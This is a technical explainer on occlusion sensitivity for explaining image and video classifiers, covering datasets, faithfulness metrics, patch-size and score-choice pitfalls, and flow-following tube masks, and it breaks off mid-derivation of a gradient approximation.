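# Occlusion sensitivity as an explanation of video classifiers

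## What is a video classifier, and what should an explanation of one tell us?

Occlusion sensitivity is a way to explain an image or video classifier's decision. It hides one part of the input, runs the classifier again, and measures how far the score for the class falls. A large fall marks the hidden part as important. Researchers developed the method for photographs and later applied it to video, where the evidence for a class can be in a particular place, at a particular moment, or in how things move.

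A video classifier is a program that assigns a short video to one of a fixed list of classes, usually human actions such as "diving" or "playing violin". It is nearly always a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples.

### From a clip to a class score

The network's input is a clip with a fixed number of frames, for example 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values at each pixel. To label a longer video, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, ran their networks on ten clips spaced evenly through it and averaged the ten predictions. Changing the clip length after training can lower accuracy. When they trained a network on 8-frame clips and tested it on 32-frame clips, its accuracy on whole videos fell from 64.8 to 59.0 percent.

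The basic operation in an image network is a convolution. A small grid of weights, the filter, slides over the picture, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The output is a new grid, a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the pattern in the filter. The filter moves only across height and width, so sliding it over a stack of 16 frames produces a single flat grid. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* that the information about time is therefore lost in the first step.

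A 3D convolution keeps the time axis. Its filter spans several frames, typically 3 frames by 3 by 3 pixels, and slides along time as well as height and width, so the output also has a time axis, which the next layer can filter again. For example, suppose a filter has the weight −1 in its earliest frame, 0 in the middle one and +1 in the latest. Over a patch that stays the same, the terms cancel and the output is zero. Over a patch that brightens, the output is positive, and playing the frames backwards flips its sign. Trained filters are messier, but this example shows how a sum of products can detect change. A network built from such filters is called a 3D convolutional neural network (3D CNN).

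The block shrinks on its way through the layers. In the 18-layer network of the 2017 comparison, a clip of 16×112×112 (frames, height, width) ends up as 512 feature maps of only 2×7×7. The network then averages each map over all its remaining positions in space and time, which leaves 512 numbers with no record of where or when anything happened. A final layer forms one weighted sum of these numbers for each class, the logit z. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

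p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class score, written f(x) for a clip x, can be either the logit or the probability. The two can behave differently, since the probability of "diving" may fall because the logit of "cliff diving" has risen, even if the logit of "diving" is unchanged.

Four networks recur in the literature on explaining video classifiers, including R3D, R(2+1)D and SlowFast. R3D is a 3D version of the ResNet, an image network in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. R(2+1)D splits every 3D filter into a filter over space followed by a filter over time. It reached 68.0 percent accuracy in a 2017 comparison, against 64.2 for R3D, and the survey *Enhancing Video Understanding* (2025) still lists the split as a noteworthy gain. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) introduced SlowFast, which runs two convolutional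 pathways side by side. The slow pathway handles appearance and takes, for example, 4 frames out of 64, while the fast pathway handles motion and takes 32, with an eighth of the channels. Side connections feed the fast pathway into the slow one, and the classifier works on the pooled output of both.

TimeSformer, introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021), uses self-attention instead of convolutions. It cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Self-attention then updates each vector with a weighted average of the others, where the weights depend on how well the vectors match. This is the central operation of the transformer, a design that came from language processing. TimeSformer's standard form updates each patch first using the patches at the same position in other frames,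 then using the patches in its own frame.

### What the datasets demand

Whether a classifier needs motion depends a good deal on the videos it has to label. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes a dataset of 13,320 videos in 101 classes, including "Diving" and "Cliff Diving". Each class is divided into 25 groups, and videos in the same group can share a background or the same people. Kinetics is far larger and more varied. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which has 400 classes and 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version with 700 classes and around 650,000 clips.

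In both collections, one frame is often enough to identify the action. For example, a violin under a chin indicates "playing violin". Kay and colleagues named some exceptions. A single image is not enough to identify "headbanging" or to tell whether a basketball player is dribbling or dunking.

*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Something-Something dataset in response to dissatisfaction with labels of this kind. Paid volunteers received a template, such as "Moving [something] from left to right", and filmed it with an object of their choice, so the object reveals little about the class. Moving something from right to left is a separate class, and some classes are pretended actions, such as pretending to put one object behind another. Later work mostly uses the second version,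 Something-Something V2.

How large is the difference? Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, measured it on people. They showed videos with the frames in random order, alternating between the left and right half of the screen so that viewers would not perceive false motion, and recorded how far recognition dropped. Most classes survived in both datasets. Something-Something had the larger share of classes that viewers could not recognise without the order, yet many of its classes did not need it either. (Shuffling removes order but leaves all the frames, so this is a milder test than showing just one.)

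The contrast is sharper for networks. Bertasius and colleagues trained two versions of TimeSformer with the same number of weights. In the first, each patch draws only on its own frame, and in the second, it draws on all frames. Their accuracies were 76.9 and 77.4 percent on Kinetics-400, but 36.6 and 58.5 percent on Something-Something V2. An explanation that ignored time would therefore miss little on Kinetics-400 and a great deal on Something-Something V2.

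### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel, region or frame of the clip a number that measures how much it mattered to the class score. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods for making these maps into three families. Gradient methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Activation methods combine feature maps from inside the network. Perturbation methods, which include occlusion sensitivity, alter the input and record how the output changes.

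The best-known activation method is Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the feature maps A_k of the last convolutional layer. For each map it averages the gradient of the class's logit over all positions, which yields a weight α_k, large if raising the values in that map would raise the logit. The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

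L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

This takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it needs little computation. But the result has only the resolution of the layer it came from. That resolution was a tolerable 14×14 for the image network VGG, but only 1×4×4 for the 50-layer versions of R3D and R(2+1)D that Uchiyama and colleagues used. Each of those 16 cells covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels in all 16 frames. If a diver leaves the board in frame 5 and enters the water in frame 12, every frame still gets the same map, and smoothly enlarging the map cannot recover the timing.

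Perturbation methods avoid this limit because they never use the inner layers. They treat the network as a black box, which in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) means having no access to its parameters, features or gradients. The user only has to feed in a clip and read the score.

That has become more valuable as the networks have changed. In early 2021 video classification still relied mainly on convolutions. The field has since moved towards transformers, and 3D CNNs are now used mainly as small networks that need little compute. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, October 2026), for example, used two 18-layer 3D CNNs, chosen to save compute, on UCF101 and two transformers, TimeSformer and Meta's newer V-JEPA 2, on Something-Something V2. It applied the same black-box procedure to all four, whereas a rival method based on attention weights could run only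 on the transformers. Uchiyama and colleagues likewise applied one occlusion method to R3D, R(2+1)D, SlowFast and TimeSformer, adjusting little beyond the sizes of the clip and the hidden square. A result from a transformer can therefore be evidence about the method, though it is weaker evidence about what a 3D CNN does with a clip.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a network labels a clip from UCF101 "Diving" with a probability of 0.9 because of the swimming pool. The score hardly changes when the diver is painted out, but it drops sharply when the water is. Suppose also that one attribution map of this clip highlights the pool and another highlights the diver's body. The map of the pool is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the output depends on. The map of the diver is plausible, and most people would prefer it because it highlights what they would look at themselves, but it is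 wrong about this network. The faithful map is also more useful, because it shows that the network may well report diving when nobody is in the pool.

This form of the distinction comes from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn that a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the real grounds of the prediction. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation or human labels. People cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because they would already need to understand the network well enough to do without the map. Petsiuk and colleagues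 had made a similar point about images, where a network might use the grass to detect a cow.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs. They also describe, without endorsing, the assumption behind a map with one number per region, which is that the regions contribute independently. This assumption fits video poorly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. No one has found a direct test of faithfulness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because researchers have to use indirect measures that make different assumptions and can disagree.

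### Three common measures

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two of these stand-ins, deletion and insertion AUC (area under the curve). Deletion removes pixels from the input, from most to least important according to the map, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the network depends on the pixels ranked highest, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts with the whole input hidden and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

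In this example, which uses invented numbers, the diving clip has four regions of equal size: pool, diver, springboard and stands. The pool map ranks them in that order, while the diver map ranks them diver, springboard, stands, pool. The table gives the probability of "Diving" after each step and the area under the straight lines joining these points.

| Measure and map | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | AUC |
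|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, pool map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, diver map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.700 |
| Insertion, pool map | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, diver map | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.300 |

The pool map scores better on both. In practice the steps are finer. Uchiyama and colleagues used 28 steps on video. They also reported insertion minus deletion as an overall score, which here would be 0.45 for the pool map and −0.40 for the diver map.

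The pointing game uses boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object. In the original version, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the object, with a tolerance of 15 pixels, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over the object classes. Uchiyama and colleagues applied the rule to each frame of a video, counting a hit when a circle with a 7-pixel radius around the highest point touched the box around the acting person. Suppose the diver map hits the box in 14 of 16 frames and the pool map hits it in only 2, as the diver reaches the water. The scores are 0.875 and 0.125, so this time the diver map scores higher. Uchiyama and colleagues say a good explanation will score high on this measure, assuming that the network has learned to use the acting person.

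## How does occlusion sensitivity work on a single image?

Occlusion sensitivity began as a test of a photograph classifier. A network that labels a picture "Pomeranian" may be using the dog, or it may be using the lawn and toys that tend to surround small dogs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) investigated this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using an eight-layer convolutional network they had trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network, then moved the square and ran it again.

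### The grey-square experiment

At each position of the square, they recorded the most probable class and the probability of the correct class. They also recorded the total activity in one feature map of the last convolutional layer, the map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. They published the results for three photographs.

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. "Pomeranian" remained the top class at most positions of the square, but the top class changed to "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third photograph, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces,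 while the probability depended on a dog. Because the final layers combine many feature maps, the most active one is a poor guide to what decides the class, and measuring the output avoids relying on it.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was clearly localising the objects. The probability did fall when the object was covered in these photographs, but three examples cannot establish how often that happens across 1,000 classes. A fall when the dog is covered also doesn't show whether the network depends on the lawn as well.

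They also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same body part alike in different pictures. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they masked an eye, the nose or a random area, and compared across the dogs how the masking changed the network's internal features. In the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent for eyes and noses, with disagreement scores of 0.067 to 0.079, than for random areas, which scored 0.107. In the seventh layer, the gap almost disappeared.

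### From score drops to an attribution map

Anyone who wants to repeat the main experiment has to choose a patch size, a stride (how many pixels the patch moves between runs), a fill and a class score. The procedure is then mechanical:

1. Run the network on the unchanged image x and note the class score f(x).
2. Place the patch in the top left corner. Set the mask m to 0 under the patch and to 1 everywhere else, and build the changed image m·x + (1−m)·v, where v holds the fill values. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, though the choice of fill is a problem in its own right.
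3. Run the network on the changed image and compute the score drop:

   s = f(x) − f(m·x + (1−m)·v)

4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat, from left to right and top to bottom, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the scan.
5. Turn the drops into a map.

The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the same formula with every fill value set to zero. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself rather than the score drop, so important places have low values in their maps instead of high ones.

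With an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 and a stride of 16, the patch's left edge can be at pixel 0, 16, 32 and so on up to 192, which makes (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions across. There are also 13 positions down, so the method needs 13 × 13 = 169 forward passes, plus one for the unchanged image.

Because the stride is half the patch width, neighbouring patches overlap. Four patches cover a typical pixel, two cover a pixel near an edge and only one covers a pixel in a corner. A common way to combine them, which *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses with 5-pixel patches and a stride of 1, is to give each pixel the average drop over all the patches that cover it:

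A(i) = (1/n_i) Σ s_k, summed over the n_i patches k that cover pixel i

If the four patches over a pixel produce drops of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the pixel gets 0.3.

Averaging blurs the map. Suppose the only cue the network uses fits into one 16-pixel cell of the grid, away from the edges, and any patch covering this cell lowers the score by 0.8. All four patches over the cell produce that drop, so the cell gets 0.8. The cells directly beside it share two of their four patches with it and get 0.4, and the diagonal neighbours share one and get 0.2. The map therefore shows a bump 48 pixels wide around a 16-pixel cue, even though the surrounding cells don't affect the score.

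Selvaraju and colleagues skipped the averaging when they made occlusion maps to compare with their Grad-CAM maps. They stored each drop at the patch's location and padded the image with zeros so that the map came out at full size. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds each relative drop, 1 − p_masked/p, to the pixels that were hidden, then divides the map by its total. On the grid above, summing would make corners look weaker than they are, because a corner pixel gets only one drop and a central pixel gets four. Dividing by the total also removes the scale, so a picture whose largest drop is 0.001 can have the same map as one whose largest drop is 0.5.

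### Patch size and stride

A 32-pixel patch covers about 2 percent of a 224-pixel image. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how patch size affects the map, using two artificial images that each showed one tennis ball on a black background. The first ball was 19 pixels wide and the second 84, and the patches ranged from 5 to 53 pixels. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. On the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps. Even the 29-pixel patch hides only about 15 percent of that ball, and the network could still recognize it from the remaining fuzz. Someone who saw only the blank map would wrongly conclude that nothing in the image mattered.

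Small changes in patch size also matter. On 1,735 ImageNet photographs, Bansal and colleagues made a 53-pixel patch one pixel larger or smaller. The maps looked nearly the same, but for two standard networks, the score for how well the maps located the object varied by about 10 percent of its mean.

Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels on one picture of a cat and a dog, and judged by eye that 35 was a good trade-off between sharp and smooth. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed an example in which the map highlighted the main subject only with the larger patches. In medical images of tissue, a large mask may remove several features together, and a small one can amplify noise, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*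 (2026). No patch size suits every picture, because the size of the relevant object is unknown beforehand. It is sensible to run several sizes and distrust whatever appears at only one of them, though this takes a lot of computation.

The stride mainly affects the amount of computation. With the 32-pixel patch, a stride of 32 needs 49 passes, a stride of 8 needs 625 and a stride of 1 needs 37,249. A small stride replaces the steps in the map with smooth slopes, but it cannot remove the blur, which comes from the width of the patch. If the stride is as wide as the patch, the patches don't overlap, so a cue that straddles the line between two of them is only partly hidden at any one time, and the map may miss it.

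### Probability, logit and saturation

Zeiler and Fergus measured the drop in a probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the drop on the logit instead, in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The two choices can produce quite different maps of the same image.

Probabilities saturate. They cannot exceed 1, so a very confident network has a surplus of evidence, and losing some of it barely shows. The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), make the effect visible because they have no upper limit. Suppose that hiding a patch lowers the log-odds by 4. If they started at 10, the probability goes from 0.99995 to 0.9975, a drop of 0.002. If they started at 2, it goes from 0.88 to 0.12, a drop of 0.76. The same loss of evidence looks about 300 times larger in the second picture. The researchers behind *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and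 Machines* (2020) met this problem when they tried to find the best crop of an image and several crops had probabilities close to 1. They ranked the crops by log-odds instead. (Statisticians call the log-odds "the logit" too, but it is a different quantity from the network's logit z.)

Logits do not saturate in this way, but they have a different weakness. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains what this means for gradient maps, and the same reasoning applies to occlusion. Imagine two networks that always output the same probabilities, but in the second, every logit also rises with the brightness of the image. Covering a bright patch of sky would lower all the logits of the second network, so its logit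 map would highlight the sky, even though the sky affects its probabilities no more than it affects the first network's.

The log-odds avoid both troubles, since in terms of the logits they are

log(p_c/(1−p_c)) = z_c − log Σ_{j≠c} exp(z_j)

and a shift common to all logits cancels. They still mix the evidence for the class with the evidence for its rivals.

That mixture matters for negative score drops, which occur when covering a region raises the score. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found regions where this happened for "tiger cat", and suggested that such regions may contain other, confusing classes. For example, suppose the logits of "cat" and "dog" are both 2 and we ignore all other classes, so that each has a probability of 0.5. If covering the dog lowers its logit to 0 and leaves the cat's at 2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88, which is a score drop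 of −0.38. Measured on the cat's logit, the drop is zero. A negative drop in probability can therefore mean that the region is evidence against the class, or only that it supports a competing class. A negative drop in the logit comes closer to the first meaning, though the fill may also have added something that resembles the class. If a map cuts off negative values, it doesn't show any of these effects.

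### Two toy classifiers

Hiding one region at a time can mislead, even with a well-chosen patch and class score. Two invented classifiers show why, each using two cues, A and B, in separate parts of the picture. Both cues have strength 0.9 when visible and 0 when hidden. The first classifier's score is the larger of the two strengths, as if either the head or the wing were enough to recognise a goldfinch. The second classifier's score is their product, as if "playing violin" required both a violin and a bow. The table adds a third classifier, which takes their average, for comparison.

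| Score | Both visible | A hidden | B hidden | Both hidden | Drop for A | Drop for B | Drop for A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Product of A and B | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of A and B | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The occlusion map for the goldfinch classifier is blank, even though the two cues account for the entire score. The map for the violin classifier assigns the full score of 0.81 to each cue, so the separate drops add up to 1.62, twice the score. The drops add up to the score only for the average.

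The reason is that a score drop includes whatever the region does in combination with others. Call the score with only A visible, minus the score with both hidden, A's own contribution, and define B's in the same way. Whatever the two contributions leave unexplained when both cues are visible is the interaction I. Then

drop for A = own contribution of A + I

and likewise for B, so the two drops together count I twice. In the violin classifier each cue contributes nothing alone and I is 0.81. In the goldfinch classifier each contributes 0.9 alone and I is −0.9, which cancels it exactly. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves a general version: a patch's occlusion score contains every interaction term that involves the patch.

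Ancona and colleagues proved that the drops from removing features one at a time add up to the drop from removing them together, for every set of features, only if the network behaves like a linear model. To measure how far real networks depart from this, they removed random sets of features from an input and correlated the actual drop with the sum of the single-feature drops. In all their experiments the correlation fell as the sets grew, and they recommend occlusion for finding the few features that matter most individually.

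A trained network can behave like the goldfinch classifier. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this with a tiny network whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. With both inputs at 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so the simplest gradient methods fail too. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructed such a case in an image network by optimising two features so that either one alone produced the same output as both together. The paper argues that a correct explanation should credit the two equally. Occlusion does score them equally, but both scores are zero.

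Two cues allow four combinations of visible and hidden. Single-patch occlusion tests three of them but never hides both cues at once, and more positions or a finer stride will not change that. With 169 patches, almost all combinations go untested. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as measuring what one patch adds to an otherwise complete image while ignoring every other combination. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and Manresa-Yee (2024), in *Local Agnostic Video Explanations*, give this limitation as the reason some methods hide several regions at once.

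### Necessary, sufficient and redundant

The toy classifiers illustrate two meanings of "important". A region is necessary if hiding it alone lowers the score, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the score. Each cue is necessary but not sufficient in the violin classifier, and sufficient but not necessary in the goldfinch classifier. Redundancy means that several regions carry the same evidence, as in the goldfinch classifier, so hiding one of them changes the score little.

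Occlusion sensitivity tests whether a region is necessary for the classifier's decision, not whether it is sufficient. If covering a region doesn't lower the score, that region may still be enough to produce the same decision by itself.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, state the definitions in terms of the label, which makes them stricter. A sufficient set is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the top class when everything else is masked, and a necessary set is a smallest set whose masking changes the top class. Their search, which also treats the network as a black box, found sufficient sets that covered about 4 percent of the image on average. The result of one kind of test may not predict the result of the other, because showing more of the picture does not always strengthen the right class. In one photograph,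 a network recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels, classified it as a newt when shown a few more, and classified it as a ladybug again when shown the complete photograph. A region that suffices on a blank background may therefore not suffice on a fuller one.

Photographs often contain redundant evidence for their class. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for small groups of patches that kept at least 90 percent of the original probability. For 80 percent of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. About 18 percent had two or more such groups with no patch in common. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched without a fixed grid, on a different network, and found at least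 two separate sufficient regions in 1,871 of 3,923 images, or 48 percent. On the same images and network, the grid search found them in 30 percent. Neither search is exhaustive, so the true share may well be higher. In images with separate sufficient regions, a patch could cover one completely and leave another intact, which can make the map faint.

In one of their examples, a network labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the regions that were sufficient for this label included part of the racket, but a third was a piece of the player's shorts, and it produced slightly higher confidence than the other two. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a similar case, in which pixels concentrated on the rim of a plate and the table behind it were enough for at least 90 percent confidence in "pizza". Neither finding contradicts Zeiler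 and Fergus's grey-square experiment, since covering the pizza might still lower the score. But a drop when the object is covered shows only that the object is necessary, and the surroundings may also be necessary, or may be sufficient without it. Zeiler and Fergus therefore had good evidence that their network used the objects in the three photographs, but not that it ignored the rest.

### Why researchers still use it

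Despite these limits, the method has stayed in use for more than a decade. The pathology review describes it as common in research on prostate cancer and other tissue images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compares it with a dozen other ways to explain classifiers of extremely large images. On synthetic images 256 pixels wide, occlusion sensitivity scored 0.967 for locating 32-pixel targets, where 1 is perfect. RISE, which hides many random regions at once, scored 0.999.

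Occlusion is appealing partly because it treats the network as a black box. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) also give this as their reason for perturbing inputs in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*. The same few lines of code work even on a commercial service that returns only scores.

The other attraction is that each value in the map, before any averaging, is a measured change in the score. A value of 0.6 means that the score fell by 0.6 when a particular patch and fill covered that part of the picture, and anyone can check this by repeating the measurement. Ancona and colleagues note that the results of methods based on backpropagation can hardly be tied to a change in the output in this way.

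Occlusion sensitivity takes more computation than Grad-CAM. The worked example needs 170 forward passes, whereas Grad-CAM needs one. This is seldom a serious obstacle for a single photograph, because the occluded images do not depend on one another and the network can process many of them in one batch.

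## How is it extended to video, and what if the object moves?

A clip is a stack of frames, so the patch that slides over a photograph can become a box that slides through the stack. The simplest box is a cuboid mask, which hides the same rectangle in several consecutive frames. The rest of the procedure is the same as for photographs, but the classifier must run many more times because the mask moves through time as well as across the picture. The object may also move out from under the mask.

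### The cuboid mask and its cost

For example, a mask of 8 frames by 16 by 16 pixels can scan a clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in steps of 4 frames and 8 pixels. The mask then has (112 − 16)/8 + 1 = 13 positions across, 13 down and (16 − 8)/4 + 1 = 3 in time, so the scan needs 3 × 13 × 13 = 507 forward passes, plus one for the unchanged clip. With steps of one frame and one pixel, the masked clips need 9 × 97 × 97 = 84,681 passes.

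In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues used a mask of this size with steps of 2 frames and 8 pixels. This gave 5 × 13 × 13 = 845 mask positions, and each map took 4.76 seconds on the 50-layer R3D. At that speed, the finest scan would take about eight minutes per clip, or about three weeks for one clip from each of the 3,783 test videos in UCF101.

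The mask can also vary in length. A mask that runs through all 16 frames needs only 169 passes, but the map contains no information about time. A mask one frame long, moved one frame at a time, needs 2,704 passes and could in principle single out a moment. However, it leaves the object visible in the other 15 frames, so the score may not drop at all. Redundancy is therefore a bigger problem in video than in photographs. Even if nothing moves, an 8-frame mask leaves half the frames unmasked.

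Motion makes this worse. Suppose a diver 16 pixels wide crosses the picture at 6 pixels per frame. A cuboid placed over the diver's starting position hides all 16 columns of the body in the first frame, 10 in the second, 4 in the third and none after that. The cuboid hides the most when it is placed where the diver moves into it and out again, covering 4, 10, 16, 10 and 4 columns in five successive frames. That is 44 of the 256 columns that the body fills over the whole clip, or 17 percent. The diver remains fully visible in the other 11 frames.

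In its other three frames, the same cuboid hides background, such as water or the springboard. If the score drops, we can't tell whether hiding the diver or the background was responsible. We can still conclude that this part of the picture mattered during these frames. Finding out whether the diver mattered requires a different mask.

### Masks that follow the object

Uchiyama and colleagues let the mask move, in a method they call Adaptive Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis (AOSA). It relies on optical flow, which is an estimate, for every pixel, of how far and in which direction the content of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The flow comes from the clip alone, so the classifier is still a black box. The steps are:

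1. Place a grid of anchor points on the first frame. With a spacing of 8 pixels on a frame 112 pixels wide, there are 14 × 14 = 196 of them.
2. Centre a rectangle, for example 16 by 16 pixels, on each anchor point.
3. Move each anchor point by the flow at its position, and centre a rectangle of the same size on the new position in the second frame. Repeat this up to the last frame. The rectangles of one anchor point form a tube mask. If the point leaves the picture, the tube ends there.
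4. Merge each tube with the tubes whose motion is most similar.
5. Hide one merged tube at a time, run the network and record the class score. Combine the scores into an attribution map.

For example, an anchor point at (40, 30) where the flow is (6, 2) moves to (46, 32), and the next step uses the flow at that position. Each position depends on the one before, so errors can build up. An error of one pixel per frame, always in the same direction, leaves the mask off by 15 pixels in the last frame, almost the mask's full width.

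The merging step deals with redundancy. A 16-pixel square covers only part of a person, and hiding an arm may change little while the rest of the body is in view. To decide which tubes belong together, the method lists the 15 frame-to-frame movements of each anchor point, two numbers for each movement, as a displacement vector v of 30 numbers. The similarity of tubes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

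Co(i, j) = v_i · v_j / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

The motion similarity of two points is 1 if they always move in the same direction at proportional speeds, 0 if they move at right angles, and −1 if they move in opposite directions. In their main experiments, Uchiyama and colleagues merged each tube with the three most similar ones by multiplying the four masks. Each mask is 0 where it hides the video, so the product hides everything that any of the four hides.

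The cosine similarity depends only on the direction of motion, not on speed or the distance between points. A point moving right at 1 pixel per frame has a similarity of 1 with a point moving right at 6 pixels per frame. The conference paper describes the merged masks as having similar positions and motions, but the formula doesn't include position, so two runners who are far apart but moving in the same direction could end up in one mask. For a point that doesn't move, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Real flow estimates are rarely exactly zero, but in a still part of the picture their direction is probably mostly noise, so masks there are probably merged mostly at random.

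Merging helped only a little. Uchiyama and colleagues compared single and merged tubes in six combinations of dataset and network. Merging raised the overall score (insertion AUC minus deletion AUC) in all six, by 0.001 to 0.019.

### Pixels that no mask covers

The last step contains a trap. If m_i is the i-th merged mask, x the clip and N the number of masks, the map in the conference paper is

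S = (1/N) Σ_i f(m_i·x) · m_i

The value of a pixel is therefore the sum of the scores from all the runs in which it stayed visible, divided by N. If hiding a pixel sharply lowers the score, the scores left out of its sum are low, so its value stays high. The formula follows RISE, which hides every region with the same probability, so each pixel is hidden in about the same number of runs. Tubes bunch together, drift apart and leave the picture, so some pixels are hidden in more runs than others.

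If no mask ever covers a pixel, its m_i is 1 in every term, so its value is the average of all N scores. No other pixel can have a higher value, because a pixel that some mask covers loses at least one term, and a probability is never negative. The map therefore shows the untested pixels as the most important.

To see how this affects the ranking, suppose the unchanged clip has a probability of 0.9 for "Diving". Of the 196 masks, four hide the diver and each lower the probability to 0.1, while the other 192 leave it at 0.9. The 196 probabilities add up to 173.2.

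| Pixel | Masks that cover it | Value in the map S | Average score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diver | 4, each leaving 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.8 |
| On the wall | 4, each leaving 0.9 | 0.865 | 0 |
| On the wall, never tested | none | 0.884 | undefined |

The untested piece of wall ranks above the diver. This can realistically happen when the camera pans, because the strip that enters at the edge of the picture has no anchor points from the first frame. The last column shows a simple fix that takes the same average that works for photographs and leaves a pixel blank if no mask covers it. The conference paper doesn't describe such a correction. Its public code may treat these pixels differently, so anyone using it should check before treating a bright margin as meaningful.

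### Replacing the runs with a gradient

Hiding 196 tubes takes 196 forward passes, and trying several random fills for each tube would multiply that number. To save time, Uchiyama and colleagues also estimate all the score drops from a single gradient. For a small change δ to the clip, the first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

where ∇f(x) holds the derivative of the class score with respect to every colour value in the clip. Hiding a region turns x into m·x + (1−m)·v, so the change is δ = (1−m)·(v−x), which is zero wherever the mask keeps the input. Substituting this gives an estimate of the score drop:

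f(x) − f(m·x + (1−m)·v) ≈ Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p)(x_p − v_p), summed over the hidden values p

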